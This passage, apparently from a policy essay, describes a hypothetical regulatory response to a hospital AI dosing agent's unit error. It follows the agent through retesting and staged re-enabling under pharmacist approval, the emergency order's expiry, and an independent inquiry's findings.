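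The repaired agent passes the test on day twelve, and officials replace the order with a narrower one that lasts until day 30. Five hospitals switch the agent's dosing function back on first, with a pharmacist approving every change. In a week, the agent proposes 17,500 changes without a unit error. With the original test, that makes 27,500 trials, which lowers the highest plausible error rate to about 0.011%, or three errors a day across all 60 hospitals. The other 55 hospitals then switch the function back on, and large dose increases still need a pharmacist's approval everywhere. By contrast, the airport shoe rule had no test for ending it and lasted almost 19 years.

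The emergency order ends on day 30. To keep the pharmacists' check permanently, regulators have to propose it as an ordinary rule and let hospitals comment. They also delete the patient records they collected, except for a sealed copy that the inquiry needs. Anthropic's commitments after the June order, by contrast, had no announced end date.

**The final report.** An independent inquiry reports on day 90, much sooner than the 360 days Canadian law allows. It establishes who knew about the unit error and when, and whether a narrower first order would have protected patients just as well. The order initially stopped dosing at 840 hospitals that did not have the fault. That was reasonable on Monday morning, so the developer receives no compensation. The developer would have a claim if the report found that officials had known from the start that the fault was limited to 60 hospitals. The inquiry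 also sends other developers an incident report on the unit error, and CISA includes the same failure in its next drill.
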